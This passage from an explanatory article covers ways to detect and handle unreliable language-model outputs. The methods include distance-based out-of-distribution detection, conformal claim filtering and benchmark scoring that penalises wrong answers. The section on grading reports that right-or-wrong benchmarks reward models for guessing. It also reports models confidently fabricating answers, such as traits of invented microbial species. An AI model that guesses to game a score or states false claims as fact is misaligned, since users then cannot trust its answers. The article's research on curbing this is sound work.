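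The perfect result at 0.9 is also weak evidence, since it depends on only three outputs. A system that is wrong 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting three in a row right. Developers who try many thresholds on the same sample will tend to pick one that did well by luck. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing a rule on one set of cases and then testing it, unchanged, on cases they had set aside.

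### A summariser outside its training data

A threshold can also stop working when the inputs change. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, using PEGASUS, a summarisation model that is long out of date. They fine-tuned it on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, then gave it other news articles, stories from Reddit, and online conversations. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

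Perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to its own text, was a better warning sign for texts that were less like news. Its AUROC was 0.851 for chat conversations and 0.909 for Reddit stories, but only 0.424 for telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. The model was, if anything, slightly more confident on the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles, possibly because a stock phrase about copyright is easy to predict token by token.

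Ren and colleagues proposed measuring how far an output lies from the training data instead. They averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens of a summary to get one vector, $w$. They also computed such vectors for the reference summaries of 10,000 BBC articles, and calculated their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, in the squared form they used, is

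$$\text{MD}(w) = (w - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (w - \mu)$$

The inverse matrix makes a gap count for more in directions where the BBC summaries hardly differ from one another. To get the relative distance, the researchers subtracted the distance to a background set, made up of summaries the model had written for general web pages:

$$\text{RMD}(w) = \text{MD}(w) - \text{MD}_{\text{background}}(w)$$

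A negative result means the summary resembles the BBC summaries more than the background, and a positive one means the opposite. Suppose the vector had only one entry, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for the BBC summaries, and a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 for the background. A summary at 10 would have a relative distance of 0 − 1, or −1. A summary at 16 would have 9 − 0.25, or 8.75.

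For CNN and the Daily Mail, the relative distance of the outputs had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.424 for perplexity. Calculating the distance takes little extra computation because the model already produces the hidden states.

A model can still summarise an unfamiliar article well. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.5 for the BBC, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for chats. A system that refused every unfamiliar input would have withheld many summaries that were nearly as good as the BBC ones. The researchers therefore combined the two scores by ranking all the summaries on each and adding the percentile ranks. The table shows how well each score's ranking matched the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

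| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both combined | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Distance barely helped distinguish good BBC summaries from bad ones, while perplexity was less useful across sources. The released summaries had the highest average rating at almost every level of coverage when the system used the combined score. It withheld summaries of chats and Reddit stories first, and released nearly all the news summaries until it was withholding more than 30% of the total. But a correlation of 0.42 is modest, and many poor summaries would still be released.

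Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate BBC summaries from the background. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles even better (0.989) but predicted quality less well (0.21), because it gave other news and chats similar scores.

The researchers expected their method to work for models like GPT-3 but did not test it on them. A general chatbot has no narrow training domain like BBC news, so a developer might instead have to measure how far a new request is from the requests used to test the system.

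### Guarantees for text

A threshold chosen by trial gives an estimate of the error rate, while conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled examples to give a guarantee. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It might return just "cat" for a clear photograph and "cat or fox" for a blurred one.

The same approach works for multiple-choice questions, but nobody can score every possible sentence. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a 2023 method by Quach and colleagues that returns a set of candidate texts and has to rely on approximations. They also point out that such prediction sets are hard to act on. Someone who asks when a drug was approved and gets three dates still has to find out which is right. *Large language model validity via enhanced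 conformal prediction methods* (2024) likewise describes prediction sets as unsuitable for many uses of language models.

Mohri and Hashimoto instead return one text and delete its doubtful claims. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the released text contains no false claim}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

To calibrate the filter, the developer has the model answer $n$ prompts, splits each answer into claims, scores the claims, and has people label them true or false. For each answer, the developer then finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose a biography has five claims:

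| Claim's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | true | true | false | true | false |

The threshold for this biography has to be just above 0.6, which also deletes the true claim at 0.5.

The developer sorts the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled examples and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9, so the developer takes the 90th. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below this value.

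The guarantee follows from counting. If a new answer comes from the same source as the 99 others, the threshold needed to remove all its false claims is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. In 90 of these positions, it is no higher than the 90th threshold, so the filter removes them all. For an error rate of 1%, the developer would have to use the highest of the 99 thresholds, and with fewer than 99 examples the system would have to delete everything.

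Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts each for biographies, search-engine questions and mathematics problems. They scored each claim by how many of five other sampled answers contained it. About a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the description of his newspaper career. On the other two tasks, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims for search questions and a tenth for mathematics.

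Deleting claims one by one suits biographies better than arguments. If the filter removes the third step of a proof, the fourth may no longer follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters answers so that the remaining steps still make sense together. The method requires a map of which steps depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) warns that a correct map may not be available in practice.

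### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over all requests. Suppose 80% of requests are about well-known people, and 98% of those biographies contain no false claims. The success rate for the other 20% could then be as low as 58% without breaking the guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calls the guarantee for claim filtering "marginal", the technical term for a guarantee that holds on average.

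The 90% success rate is also an average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration examples, the true success rate for any one sample will typically be within about three points of 90%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing, the results had a standard deviation of about nine points. Part of that spread must come from the small size of the test halves.

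The counting argument also requires new requests to resemble the calibration examples. A filter calibrated on BBC articles carries no guarantee for CNN articles, and the developer may get no warning if it fails.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many mistakes in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies that they labelled the claims themselves, counting subjective claims as correct. If an entailment model supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only correctness as labelled by that model.

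Finally, the guarantee doesn't require the text to be useful. It would hold even if the claims had random scores, though the filter would then delete many more true ones. An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If a system returned nothing for 50 of 100 requests and made false claims in 10 of the other 50 answers, it would meet the 90% target, but one in five of the non-empty answers would contain a false claim. In the biography test, most texts lost about half of their claims, so the method was not simply refusing the hard cases. A summary of a drug trial could still count as a success after the filter deleted a true but low-scoring claim about side effects.

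### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also abstain by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random date still has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Guessing can therefore only help the score. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up favouring those that lead to more guessing.

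The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers out of ten, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than an answer judged fair despite factual errors.

Grading is only part of the researchers' explanation for hallucinations. Models also learn facts less reliably when those facts appear only once in the training text, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary, because they cannot work them out from a pattern. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but claims that they give developers a reason to tolerate them.

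Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. The test sets a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip.) At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average. At 70% it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so the model should abstain.

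The same formula can help a developer set a release threshold. If a wrong output does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and withholding an output does neither harm nor good, the system should release only outputs that are more than 75% likely to be right. This works only if the scores are well calibrated.

A penalty can completely change how two models compare. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column applies a penalty of 3 to their results, although the models were not told of any penalty.

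| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −46 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −210 |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy across all questions, but it was right on only 21% of those it answered, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. With this penalty, both would have scored higher by never answering. Under instructions that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed much more often and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

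The team also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's average rising from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the rule.

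The safeguard also improved scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero. In that setting, however, the researchers had changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This result therefore does not show that a model can abstain without reducing accuracy.

### Objections and uptake

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target. A test without a stated target is therefore closer to normal use, and a model that follows a stated target in a test may still guess when someone asks an ordinary question. Some errors do more harm than others, so a single penalty can't suit them all. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" fit short answers better than long texts, which are often partly right.

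Penalties also magnify the effect of faulty tests, which matters for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to add penalties to benchmarks such as SWE-bench. If a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct patches, a perfect coding agent would score 90% under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 3, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points per task. With a penalty of 9, it would average zero, the same as an agent that never submitted a patch.

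Some developers already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This amounts to a confidence target of 50%.

Others have built the idea into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which appeared shortly before the 2025 preprint, reports that rewarding models only for right answers often makes their calibration worse. Its alternative also rewards accurate statements of confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward of this kind,

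$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and one stated with 20% confidence gets only −0.04. After training, a developer can choose any threshold and withhold answers whose stated confidence falls below it.

Just telling a model it may abstain is less dependable. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented microbial species and told them they could answer "NA" if they did not know the species. The models made up an answer 33.6% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. Since "NA" was always right on this test, a low rate doesn't show that a model would answer when it should.

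### Alternatives to withholding

Withholding outputs protects users from errors but leaves them with no output at all. In the example of ten outputs, a threshold of 0.6 lowers the number of users who get a correct output from seven to six. Other ways of handling a low score can keep the system more useful to them.

| Response | Summaries | Dialogue | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Say that a figure is uncertain | Give the year instead of an exact date | Say which functions are untested |
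| Ask a question | Ask who will read the summary | Ask which treaty the user means | Ask what a form should do with an invalid date |
| Cite a source | Link each claim to a passage in the document | Link to an official page | Point to the library's documentation |
| Run more checks | Compare each claim with the document | Search for the answer | Run more tests |
| Pass the case on | Send it to an editor or doctor | Transfer the user to a member of staff | Ask a maintainer to review the patch |

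Hedging works best when a vaguer answer is still useful. "Sometime in autumn" may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly when a birthday is. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding may be safer when an error could do serious harm. Stating exact probabilities can also sound absurd, as in their example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

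Asking the user a question helps only when the request is missing information. Uncertainty scores don't distinguish missing information from a gap in the model's knowledge, so a developer may need a separate check for missing details.

Citations let users check claims themselves. This is easiest with a summary, because the source document is at hand. In dialogue, the cited page may be wrong, as it was for the invented election polls. A chatbot can also withhold one candidate reply and send another, as LaMDA did with its safety filter.

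For code, running more tests is usually the best first response, because the results are evidence that does not depend on the model's confidence. If a test fails, an agent can revise the program and try again. If the test still fails, the agent can hand over the program with the failing test, so the user knows where to look.

Passing doubtful cases to a person can recover most of the answers lost by withholding. If a reviewer checks the three outputs below 0.6 in the example and corrects the two wrong ones, nine of the ten users get a right output after three reviews instead of ten. Chatrath and colleagues apply this to audits of hospital records. One audit checks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict, its confidence and the passages it relied on, and a clinician can take over the doubtful cases. Without the passages,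 the clinician would have to search the whole record again and would save little time.
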